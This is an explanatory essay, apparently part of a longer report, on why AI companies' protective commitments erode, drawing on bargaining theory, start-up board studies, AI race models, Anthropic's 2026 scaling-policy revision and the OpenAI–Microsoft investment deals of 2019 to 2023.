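Binding oneself is risky because the talks may collapse if both sides do it, and a lab short of cash would probably suffer more from that than its funder. But desperation can sometimes help. Schelling borrowed the term "coercive deficiency" for the tactic of spending a year's budget so early that the need for more money becomes irresistible. A lab close to bankruptcy might get a rescue on good terms from a funder whose own products depend on its models.

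### Negotiators with stakes of their own

The analysis so far treats the lab as one person who values the term at 30. But executives negotiate for the lab, advised by lawyers and watched by employees, and their interests may differ from the lab's. Schelling remarked in a footnote that agents' rewards may depend more on whether they reach an agreement than on how good its terms are.

Suppose the lab's executives own shares and value the protective term at only 10. The lab could keep the term by paying the funder 20 in shares, but the executives would rather give up the term, which is worth less to them. They might even sell it when the lab needs no new money, since the funder would pay up to 20 and they would accept anything above 10. A conflict of interest can therefore lead a lab to give up protective terms even when it doesn't depend on the funder.

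*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, applies a similar idea to employees and suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards to resist profit-seeking shareholders, then gave large financial stakes to people and companies they couldn't do without, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. A few months earlier, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within days.

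The chapter presents its account of those events as partly speculative. Employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a decision that surprised them, and they would also have had a financial reason to act as they did. But the episode shows that a board with full formal authority may be unable to use it if enough staff can leave together.

Personal stakes can also protect a term. An executive who joined for the mission, or whose reputation depends on it, may value a safety rule more than the other shareholders do and refuse a deal they would accept.

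### Evidence from other organizations

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organizations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they need. They expected compliance to be strongest when a resource is vital, its provider is free to withhold it, and few others can supply it. Their theory, called resource dependence theory, raises the worry that mission-driven organizations will drift toward what their funders want.

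Drift can also happen without a dominant funder. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter takes the term "amoral drift" from Hart and Luigi Zingales, who applied it to companies with many small shareholders. In their model, a bidder offers to buy such a company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", such as by polluting more. Each shareholder's vote is too small to affect the outcome, so even those who would prefer a clean company sell. Managers who want to keep control adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder can. The chapter also reviews research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. These companies have been relatively profitable, and some scholars think they are better able to keep to their missions, though opinions differ on how long such structures last.

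More detailed evidence exists on ordinary start-ups, which also return to investors every year or two. Their founders usually want to protect their own control, so these companies are only a rough guide to organizations protecting a mission. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) tracks who held the board seats at 7,780 American start-ups funded by venture capital between 2002 and 2017. Entrepreneurs controlled 47% of the boards at the first financing. At the second, 36% of boards had shared control, meaning that neither side had a majority and independent directors could break a tie. By the fourth, venture capitalists controlled 62% of boards.

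This pattern resembles the three-round example, but it could have other causes. Investors own more of the company after each round, and founders may matter less once the product exists. Ewens and Malenko found that changes in ownership explained only part of the shift. They also tested whether the need for capital mattered, using the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud service, which let many start-ups rent computers they would otherwise have had to buy. Investors became significantly less likely to control the board in the industries that benefited most, compared with other industries. This is better evidence than the shift over rounds, because the start-ups did not choose when the cloud service would arrive.

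Entrepreneurs also seem to keep more control when they have other possible funders. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round among start-ups first funded in 2003, but only about 25% among those first funded in 2013. The supply of private capital grew a great deal between those years. Many other things changed too, but entrepreneurs were also more likely to keep control when local investors had more unspent money.

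An earlier study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, which Hart summarizes, found the opposite pattern. In 213 investments in 119 companies, venture capitalists had less control in late rounds. They took full control when a company did badly and gave most of it up when the company did very well. Ewens and Malenko's sample is far larger, but they counted only board seats, while Kaplan and Strömberg also looked at votes and other rights. Hart attributed the decline in control to late-round companies needing less cash relative to their future profits. If he is right, the number of rounds matters less than how much cash a company still needs relative to its expected profits.

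Financial terms show little sign of steady erosion. In *Changing the Nexus*, Bengtsson and Sensoy (2009) compared 227 venture capital contracts with those from the same companies' previous rounds. They examined six terms that set who gets paid and when, such as dividends and the right to be paid first. All six stayed the same in 58% of cases. The new contract was more favorable to investors in 19% and less favorable in 18%, and the rest were mixed. Yet 82% of the companies had reported at least one major change in their business since the last round. When Bengtsson and Sensoy compared each new contract with one from a similar but unrelated company, only 5% matched, so the stability was not due to everyone using a standard form.

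Existing terms were fairly secure too. Investors from the previous round lost their shares or special rights in only 6% of cases, although smaller adjustments were common. These investors resemble a lab with a term in force, since nobody could change their rights without their agreement. They made concessions more often when the company's value had not risen. In the published study, Bengtsson and Sensoy (2015) reported that after poor performance, existing investors tended to let new ones be paid first or to give up their own rights altogether.

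Bengtsson and Sensoy doubted that new investors' bargaining power alone could explain such changes, because powerful investors could simply have asked for a lower share price. They suggested that new investors would not invest until earlier investors' claims shrank, because those claims came first and part of the benefit of the new money would otherwise go to the earlier investors. A funder may insist on changing an old term that reduces the return on new money, such as a cap on investors' profits, even if the company has plenty of shares to offer. A requirement to test models may not reduce that return.

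### When the theory predicts erosion

A lab will probably give up a protective term if four conditions hold. First, the lab can't continue for long under its existing contract and values the new money more than the term. Second, the funder gains something from the change. Limits on the funder's profits or on its access to the lab's technology are therefore more at risk than safety rules that barely affect it, which should survive even in a very weak lab's contract. Third, the lab can't offer the funder enough of something else, or its negotiators would rather not. Fourth, the negotiators have the power to give up the term.

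How a lab negotiates in good years should help show whether it gave up protective terms because it was short of money or because its negotiators had a conflict of interest. A lab that was only short of money should try to recover the terms when it becomes richer. Negotiators who care less about the terms than the mission requires may give up more of them even in good years and never ask for any back.

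## Other explanations: competition, correction and terms that never bound

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. To explain the change, the company cited its rivals, not its investors. Some defenders of the change thought the old rule had been a bad one, and some critics thought it had never bound the company. If any of these explanations is right, a safety commitment can weaken without a funder or computing supplier asking for it.

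### Rivals who would not stop

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the argument from competition. It holds that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one paused while the rest went on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported the remark in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

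*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of this kind. Careful developers pay for safety and move more slowly, while careless ones move faster but risk causing a disaster. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate such a race between two developers. Winning is worth 100, and being careful costs 10. A careless developer always beats a careful one, and two equally fast developers are equally likely to win. A careless winner has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize.

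| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 40, B gets 40, no disaster | A gets −10, B gets 70, 30% risk of disaster |
| A is careless | A gets 70, B gets −10, 30% risk of disaster | A gets 35, B gets 35, 30% risk of disaster |

Each developer gets more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up with 35 when they could have had 40. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that cares more about its mission than about winning has a further reason to race. The risk of disaster is 30% whether one developer is careless or both are, so A's restraint would lower its payoff by 45 and make nobody safer. If A could keep up with B while running only a 20% risk, its presence in the race would lower the average risk to 25%.

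One possible solution is a competitor-contingent commitment, a safety promise that applies only if rivals behave in a stated way. Anthropic's new policy includes such promises. If A could bind itself to be careful exactly when B is, B would get 40 by being careful and 35 otherwise, so it would be careful too. But A would gain 30 by breaking its word once B had slowed down, and A may not know what B is doing.

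The promise also fails if B thinks the danger is small. If B put the risk of disaster at 10%, it would expect 45 from a careless race and 40 from a careful one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, seems to see some rivals this way. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defense of the change, he denied that current conditions fit the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity.

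### How the number of rivals matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n AI teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

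Assume that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. Gain and cost balance when s = µ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster

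1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Each extra team makes every team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by cutting corners. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Adding rivals does not always increase the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting (µ = 5, with e = 0.5), the formula for this case gives a risk of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. But knowing their own capabilities can also increase the risk teams face. With µ and e back at 1, the risk for two teams is 67% with that knowledge and 50% without it. This is a problem for competitor-contingent promises,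 some of which require a developer to know how far ahead it is.

No team in this model needs a funder, but teams still cut safety. The same is true of a more recent model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), in which labs choose how much of their computing to spend on making AI systems more capable. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the differences between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

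Gan also explains why the labs hurry. When three labs are racing, each lab will delay another month only if doing so lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, on a scale where 0.01 is roughly one percentage point when the danger is small. Under a rule that bound all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. Most of the rest arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds.

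In his model, however, restraint by one lab does have some effect. When one lab slows down a great deal, its rivals also slow down, though by less, because a careful lab is less of a threat to their chances. One lab's restraint still achieves much less than a common rule, but the invented table above, which gives it no effect, is an exaggeration.

### Has the race forced anyone's hand?

Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and repeated those words in another version of the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was arguably ahead of its rivals when it dropped the promise. If every developer gives up its limits because it thinks others might race, that belief is enough to start the race. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI,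 add that a company that believes this argument should be pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

Karnofsky answers that waiting would have been worse. A company that dropped its promise at the last possible moment would signal to rivals that companies abandon safety rules as soon as the rules put them at a disadvantage, and he thought that moment could come fairly soon. He also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. This is a fair defense of acting early, but it makes the competition argument hard to test, because an expected race would justify the same revision as one already under way.

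Competition may also be why dependence hurts. Karnofsky expected a pause by Anthropic to help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. If investors prefer the leader, a lab that has to raise money every year can't risk falling behind, whereas a lab with its own income might survive a slow year. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it has a rich parent company. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study with human participants, also suggests that lagging makes people careless, though executives may behave differently from volunteers.

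### Rules written too early

Karnofsky doesn't think competition was the main reason for Anthropic's revision. In his view it was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws.

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces. Anthropic expected tests to show when a model had become capable enough to need stricter safeguards, but the results were much less clear. It explained that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, though passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. By the time longer laboratory studies finish, a more powerful model is available.

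Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic gave the example of security against the most capable state hackers, a standard the research institute RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky argues that the old rule did harm even before it forced a pause. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. He also worries that the policy drew security staff toward a few prominent measures and away from many duller improvements.

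The policy worked better where its target was difficult but achievable. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, a task that required many busy teams to cooperate. He wants revisions judged on their merits. He wrote that it "should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy.

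Critics in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought this went too far to count as a correction. One commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the rule that it would stop if it didn't have them, and wrote that people had made career decisions based on that rule. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that other projects of his had ended up almost unrecognizable.

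He may be right about that, but if the prospect of a pause distorts a company's judgment of its own models, another possible remedy was to have outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic instead removed most of the penalty for an unwelcome finding, and Williams and Freund note that the new reporting system still relies largely on the company's own account. Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many people in AI safety have social ties to Anthropic's staff or might hope for donations from them.

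A series of loosening revisions is not proof of bad faith. Karnofsky and others derived the original targets from what would make the risk low, without first establishing what a company could achieve. Drafts written that way would mostly be too strict, so honest corrections would loosen them more often than tighten them.

### A smaller share of a larger company

OpenAI and Microsoft justify revising terms differently, arguing that giving up part of a mission's claim can benefit the mission. When OpenAI abolished its cap on investors' returns, its chair, Bret Taylor, said that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more as the company succeeded, according to Fortune. The nonprofit would spend the money on philanthropy.

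Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same case in May 2026 when he testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft brought by Elon Musk, an early OpenAI donor. "If the pie became larger, obviously the nonprofit would benefit," he said, as quoted in Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). He added that Microsoft's investment had helped create one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. But he also testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders and that it had negotiated the best deal it could get, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

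Whether the nonprofit gains depends on how large the company becomes. The table uses a simplified example in which the caps would have let investors take $500 billion in total before the nonprofit received everything else. It compares that arrangement with the nonprofit's 26% of ordinary shares, ignoring employees' claims and later sales of stock.

| Total returns from the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares | Total returns at which 26% would match the caps |
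|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion | $0 |
| $1,000 billion | $500 billion | $260 billion | $1,923 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $4,500 billion | $1,300 billion | $17,308 billion |

On these figures, the nonprofit does better with shares if the company returns less than about $676 billion. Above that, the nonprofit breaks even only if removing the caps makes the company considerably larger. In the last row, which shows the kind of enormous success the caps were meant for, the company would have to return about three and a half times as much.

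In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought more than $500 billion plausible, though he granted that the nonprofit still held a great deal. Defenders can reply that investors would not have supplied the money under the old terms, so the nonprofit would have had a larger share of a smaller company. Nobody can know how large that company would have become. The argument also applies only to financial terms, because more money doesn't compensate the nonprofit in the same way for losing a veto over a dangerous release.

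### Promises with nothing behind them

At the same trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about his earlier testimony that a cap on investors' profits would have kept the company within its agreements. Musk answered that "it depends on how high the cap is" and that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). Musk owns a competing AI company, but people with less at stake have also doubted that the cap was much of a limit.

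OpenAI set its profit cap separately for each investor. In *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, noted that the cap would reportedly rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. He concluded that OpenAI "tends to negotiate profit caps" and was not really a capped-profit company. However, Altman had said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits, apparently for new investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that in early 2023 Microsoft was targeting a return of about seven times its investment. A single-digit cap might have affected that plan, though a hundredfold cap would not have.

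Investors wanted OpenAI to remove the cap, which suggests that it mattered to them even though it was very high. Suppose an investor has a hundredfold cap and a 1% chance of making a thousand times the original stake. In that case the cap takes away 900 times the stake, so on average it costs the investor nine times the stake. A cap that almost never takes effect can therefore still be worth a lot to the nonprofit. Investors may also have wanted a simpler structure, since Altman complained that the old one was complex.

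The case against the scaling policies is stronger, because a company could escape them in several ways. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, which made all its commitments conditional in principle. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, said that the early versions also had "ambiguities you could drive a truck through". Karnofsky doubts that any leading AI company would ever slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

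Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, also objected that if a company can change its pause commitment at any time, it has not committed to pausing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that he had never given the policy any credence.

Habryka's own experience complicates the claim that there was no binding commitment to erode. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they used it to answer his criticism. Many employees evidently took the policy seriously, since they built new defenses to comply with it. The pressure Karnofsky felt over the thresholds is also hard to explain if everyone expected to ignore them.

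Sceptics can answer that the policy had force only while it demanded little. Anthropic described the safeguards it had put in place as reasonably affordable, and it dropped the promise to pause before that promise had made it pause. Yudkowsky complains that AI companies promise to do something expensive later and then back out when the time comes. But a rule can bind a company until following it demands too much, and Anthropic's employees may not have known where that limit was.

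Anthropic's written commitments became weaker even if nobody believed the strictest parts. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add the stricter ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. That counts as erosion because the company can now do by default what previously required an exception.

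### Telling the explanations apart

A change can have more than one cause, and its timing often fits several. If a company loosens a rule a month after a rival's release and a month before a funding round, both competition and dependence are plausible explanations. It helps to ask whom the old rule hurt. A cap on returns costs investors money but doesn't slow research, so competition explains its removal only if the company needs those investors to keep up. A long testing requirement slows the company but may cost its funder little, so competition is the more likely explanation for loosening it.

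What the mission's guardian receives in return for giving up a term also helps distinguish these explanations. Nobody would give much to remove a term that never bound them, and a fair correction should leave the guardian at least as well placed as before. A dependent organization may accept less than the term was worth to it.

| Explanation | When terms change | Which way they change | What the mission receives | What happens once other partners appear |
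|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | When the developer urgently needs money or computing and a deal is open | Toward the partner's interests, while terms that cost the partner nothing survive | New resources, but less than full value for the term | Erosion slows, and the developer tries to recover lost terms |
| Competition | When rivals catch up or seem likely to race | Rules that slow development weaken, including at companies that fund themselves | No payment from a partner, perhaps promises that depend on rivals | Little relief, since new funders may back rivals too; rules return if rivals accept the same limits |
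| Correction | After tests or experience reveal a fault | Either way, though overambitious first drafts mostly loosen | A better safeguard or a stake of at least equal value | No particular change, because revisions follow new evidence |
| Terms that never bound | At any time, but especially before a term would first become expensive | The text weakens while conduct stays much the same | Little or nothing | New promises are as easy to escape as the old ones |

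## Did concessions follow need? OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and each time the two companies renegotiated what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology. We can therefore compare what OpenAI needed on each date with what it gave up.

Most of the evidence became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautioned that the exhibits were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The contract terms are more reliable because the judge listed them in a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*) and neither side disputed them. No court decided whether the deals betrayed OpenAI's mission. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according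 to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

### The search for computing power, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion. Less than a seventh of that sum had arrived by the end of 2020, according to figures in a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

At first, cloud companies were keen to help. Amazon provided $50 million of computing for $10 million. When that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman negotiated a donation from Microsoft of computing worth $50 million over three years. He told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about terms, especially marketing commitments. Microsoft mainly wanted publicity for Azure, its cloud service. OpenAI had a choice of suppliers and gave up nothing that protected its mission.

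OpenAI's needs soon outgrew such gifts. In 2017 it wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives decided this would cost them too much, so OpenAI went to Google. By January 2018 a Microsoft manager was struggling to find anyone in the company willing to sponsor a larger deal. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the processors used to train AI). He also worried that OpenAI would move to Amazon and disparage Microsoft as it left.

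OpenAI had therefore used three of the largest cloud companies within about two years and could still move between them, but it had difficulty paying for computing. The founders had concluded in 2017 that donations would not be enough, and Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. After he left the board in February 2018, OpenAI decided to create a company that could take investors' money. It did this because it needed capital, but there is no sign that Microsoft asked for it. When Scott heard about the commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew.

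### The first billion, 2019

The new company opened in March 2019 with a cap on investors' returns. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so in TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment could earn up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the $2 billion above the cap, but it would get nothing if the share came to $900 million.

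OpenAI also adopted a conflict-of-interest rule for the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions to pay investors.

Microsoft, which had not taken part in the first round, invested $1 billion in July 2019, and OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's return, Fortune (2019) reported. The court record shows that Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion, or 20 times its investment. That multiple was much lower than the first investors' cap, as OpenAI had said it expected, but it was still generous. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The cap did not limit Azure revenue,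 and Hood noted that Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its investment if OpenAI succeeded.

Other investors and employees also had caps. An OpenAI representative testified that the total was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the profits only after the company had paid that much. Mowshowitz cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion. The caps therefore did little for the nonprofit unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

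Microsoft's rights also had a non-financial limit. It became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI, but it would lose access to later models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. Simon Willison, a software developer, collected the public wording of this AGI clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). He points out that a contract that depends on AGI needs something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". The vagueness probably favored OpenAI at first, because its board would make the declaration, although Microsoft could presumably have challenged a doubtful one in court.

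In return for the money, OpenAI agreed to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft, which would build it a supercomputer. Microsoft also got an exclusive license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to, and would refuse if a license conflicted with its mission.

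The restriction on open-source release was in tension with the nonprofit's founding certificate, which said it would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". In April 2020, nine months after the Microsoft deal, OpenAI amended the certificate to say it would seek to "distribute" the technology instead. This is mild erosion, since "when applicable" had always allowed exceptions. The same amendment made the nonprofit's specific purpose more demanding, changing it from funding AI research to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Microsoft deal may have prompted the change to the open-source wording, but a company that hoped to sell access to its models had reason to make it anyway.

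### A veto resting on 85%

The most lasting concession of 2019 was probably Microsoft's approval right. OpenAI's investors were limited partners, who put in money and share the profits but do not run the business. Certain "Major Decisions" needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed more than half the money. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed about 85%, so OpenAI could do none of these things without its consent.

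The veto also weakened OpenAI's pledge to merge with a like-minded organization if that would avoid a dangerous race. Microsoft was the investor with the most to lose from such a merger, and from July 2019 the merger needed its consent.

If the approval rule was already in the partnership agreement before Microsoft invested, its wording did not have to change for Microsoft to gain a veto. Many small investors would have shared the approval right, but nobody else had put in much money, so it became one company's veto. Comparing versions of the agreement would not reveal this drawback of relying on a single funder. The veto mattered again when OpenAI sought its recapitalization in 2025.

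OpenAI seems to have had few alternatives when it agreed to this. Nadella testified in 2026 that other potential investors had declined to invest, Quartz reported. He was defending Microsoft's conduct and had reason to stress the risk it had taken. Still, if Microsoft's $1 billion made up about 85% of the limited partners' contributions, the others had together contributed less than $200 million.

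Microsoft wanted the deal too. In a June 2019 email, Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted to invest. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, would have preferred the company to do its own work.

The cap, the AGI clause and the nonprofit's control survived, and OpenAI may have fought for them. But Microsoft also gave up little by accepting these terms in 2019. AGI looked remote, Hood didn't think the cap would constrain much, and Microsoft expected to earn its money from Azure.

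### Two billion more, 2021

The 2019 contract had ended OpenAI's early freedom to choose its suppliers, so when it needed a larger supercomputer, it could not turn to Google or return to Amazon. Microsoft had also gained more control over the technology. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the next month include the words "we are effectively owning", and the judge presumed that the missing word was OpenAI.

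In February 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating a second investment. Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI wanted to do everything it could to make Microsoft commercially successful and was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He said he wanted to make Microsoft a lot of money quickly and for the team to be enthusiastic about investing soon.

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, an impatient party accepts worse terms, and Altman's email reads as if he was in a hurry. But people also write warm emails to investors whose demands they don't intend to meet. The final contract is better evidence, though it is mixed.

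Microsoft invested $2 billion in March 2021, agreed to build more supercomputing capacity, and received wider rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology. Brockman had said in 2019 that OpenAI was free to refuse a license, and the wider rights presumably reduced that freedom. But Microsoft's return on the new money was capped at $12 billion, six times the investment, which supports Altman's remark that year that caps had fallen to single-digit multiples.

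Microsoft may have accepted the lower multiple because it thought success more likely after GPT-3, which appeared between the two deals. The lower multiple therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had become a stronger negotiator. If Microsoft would receive either the full cap or nothing, and we ignore its cloud revenue and the cost of waiting, it would break even on average at 20 times if OpenAI had a 5% chance of success, and at six times if the chance were about 17%.

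The companies did not disclose this investment until January 2023, so donors and the public could not object to its terms for almost two years.

### Ten billion, 2023

In March 2019 OpenAI said it would focus entirely on developing technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. By 2022 the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes made at the time by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach the target to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman told her the same about Microsoft's continued funding. OpenAI enlarged its commercial team and built up its business with corporate customers.

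This is the most direct evidence that Microsoft's money changed what OpenAI did. It isn't evidence that a commitment eroded, because OpenAI had described its plans in 2019 without promising to avoid revenue. Even so, Fortune (2023) spoke to former employees who had left over shifts in culture and strategy, including less emphasis on making AI widely available.

Some of the pressure on the nonprofit came from OpenAI's own management. In February 2022 Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a restructuring that would remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". "Private benefit risk" presumably meant the legal danger of a charity serving private interests. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Microsoft proposed the restructuring. The nonprofit kept control in the deal that followed.

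Negotiations over that deal began in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. The chatbot reached 100 million users within two months. Its success made OpenAI far more attractive to investors but left it badly short of computing power. Altman told Nadella in early 2023 that the service could handle 6 million users a day and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Microsoft invested $10 billion that January.

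| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| Most it could receive | $20 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion at first | $92 billion |
| Return at the cap | 20 times | 6 times | 6 times at first | About 7 times |

A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. That is exactly the sum of the three caps, so it was probably the most Microsoft could receive, and the company was projected to reach that limit if all went well. In 2019 Hood had thought the cap would barely constrain Microsoft's gains, but by 2023 it appeared to limit them.

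The cap on the 2023 investment was also due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. The first increase would take it from $60 billion to $72 billion, and the fourth to about $124 billion. If the increase applied to the whole amount and OpenAI paid Microsoft less than $12 billion in the first year, Microsoft would end that year further from its cap than it began. The nonprofit might therefore have to wait a very long time for its share.

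Such a clause can have an innocent reason, since money that arrives late is worth less and a fixed cap penalizes an investor whose project takes longer than expected. But OpenAI had told the public to expect lower caps as it made progress. Although OpenAI had become much less risky since 2021, Microsoft received the same multiple as before, and this time the multiple would grow, exceeding the 2019 multiple of 20 by 2031.

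The AGI clause also changed, according to a report by The Information that Willison cites. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion, most of it Microsoft's share.

This definition had little in common with the one in OpenAI's charter. A system could outperform people at most work and still not count if strong competition kept its profits low, while a less capable one might count if enough people paid for it. The board could no longer end Microsoft's rights by judging that OpenAI had built what the charter described. If the report is accurate, this was the most serious weakening of any protective term between 2019 and 2023.

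Microsoft had a plausible reason besides greed to want the new definition. It was building products on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's board could exploit that dependence because it could declare AGI whenever it liked.

### Who depended on whom

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers and lost control of the market. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving much of its core AI development to another company. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, so giving one to OpenAI meant diverting scarce computing from its own researchers.

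By mid-2026 Microsoft had spent more than $100 billion on the partnership, including its $13 billion investment, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in 2 years*. Most of this went on infrastructure and hosting, and Microsoft incurred most of the cost before receiving any revenue from OpenAI. Much of the spending came after 2023, but the deals committed Microsoft from the start to building the infrastructure first.

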